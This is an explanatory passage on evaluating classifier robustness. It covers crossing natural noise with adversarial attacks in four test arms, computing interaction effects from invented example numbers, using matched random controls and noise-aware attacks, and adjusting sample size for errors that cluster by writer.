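On clean inputs, the smaller attack never works. With noise, it causes a failure in 16% of cases, although noise alone would do so in only 2%. The larger attack always works on clean inputs, but noise prevents the failure in 16% of cases by shifting the score the other way. An evaluator who tested only one of these attacks would conclude either that noise harms the model or that it protects it. Testing several attack sizes avoids this mistake.

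### Four arms

To measure these effects, an evaluator needs to test four conditions: clean inputs, inputs with natural noise, inputs with an attack, and inputs with both. The following example uses invented numbers for the share of 1,000 messages that a classifier gets wrong.

| | Clean | Natural noise |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 20% |
| Attack | 45% | 50% |

The attack adds 40 points on clean messages and 30 on noisy ones. The difference between these two figures is the interaction:

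$$(F_{\text{both}}-F_{\text{noise}})-(F_{\text{attack}}-F_{\text{clean}})=30-40=-10 .$$

The interaction can be negative even if the noise didn't weaken the attack, because noise had already broken some messages and left the attack fewer to break. On clean messages, the attack broke 40 of every 95 that the classifier had got right, or 42%. If it broke the same share of the 80% that survived the noise, the failure rate under noise and attack together would be 53.7%. The observed rate was 50%, so the noise seems to have made this attack slightly less effective.

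Opposing effects can still cancel out in the average. If the same messages go through all four arms, the evaluator can group them by which arms caused failures. This table continues the invented example.

| Result in the first three arms | Messages | Wrong with both noise and attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong even when clean | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong with noise and wrong with the attack | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong only with noise | 90 | 90 |
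| Wrong only with the attack | 340 | 240 |
| Right in all three | 460 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

Noise made the attack fail on 100 messages. On another 60, the model made an error only when noise and the attack were combined. A test without the fourth arm, which combines the two, would have counted those 60 as safe. The evaluator should use the same noisy version of each message in the noise-only and combined arms, because different noise could change the answer and look like an interaction. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the comparison also needs reruns.

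Each attack arm needs its own matched random control. Suppose the failure rate under attack is 45% on clean messages and 50% on noisy ones, while random edits of the same size and kind give 12% and 30%. The attacker's choice of edits then accounts for 33 points on clean messages but only 20 on noisy ones. The noise share, which is the fraction of the attack's increase over the failure rate without edits that random edits also produce, rises from 18% to 33%. In this example, natural noise has made the classifier more sensitive to disturbance in general, so a random baseline from clean messages would exaggerate how much the attacker's choice matters in use.

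The arm that combines noise and an attack should also include an attack that accounts for the noise. An attacker who knows the exact noise can search for a change that works on the noisy message. One who knows only what kind of noise to expect can search for a change that works on average over many noisy versions. If such a search raised the failure rate in the example from 50% to 62%, the apparent protection would have come from testing an attack that ignored the noise.

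The natural noise has to come from records of real use. For text, the evaluator can collect messages as people wrote them and have someone correct the errors, which gives a noisy and a clean version of each. Inserting recorded errors into unrelated clean text takes less work, but it separates the errors from the people and situations that produced them. For a robot, the evaluator can record how a sensor's readings differ from those of a more accurate instrument, then replay the whole sequence of differences in order, because shuffling them would turn gradual drift into noise that is unrelated from one step to the next.

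Because errors cluster by person, the uncertainty depends on the number of writers as well as the number of messages. If n messages come in groups of m per writer, and the correlation between the outcomes of two messages from the same writer is ρ, they carry about as much information about the average failure rate as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent messages. With 20 messages from each of 50 writers and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 messages are worth about 150. Two messages from each of 500 writers would be worth about 770, and would give a better chance of including the few people whose errors cause most of the failures.
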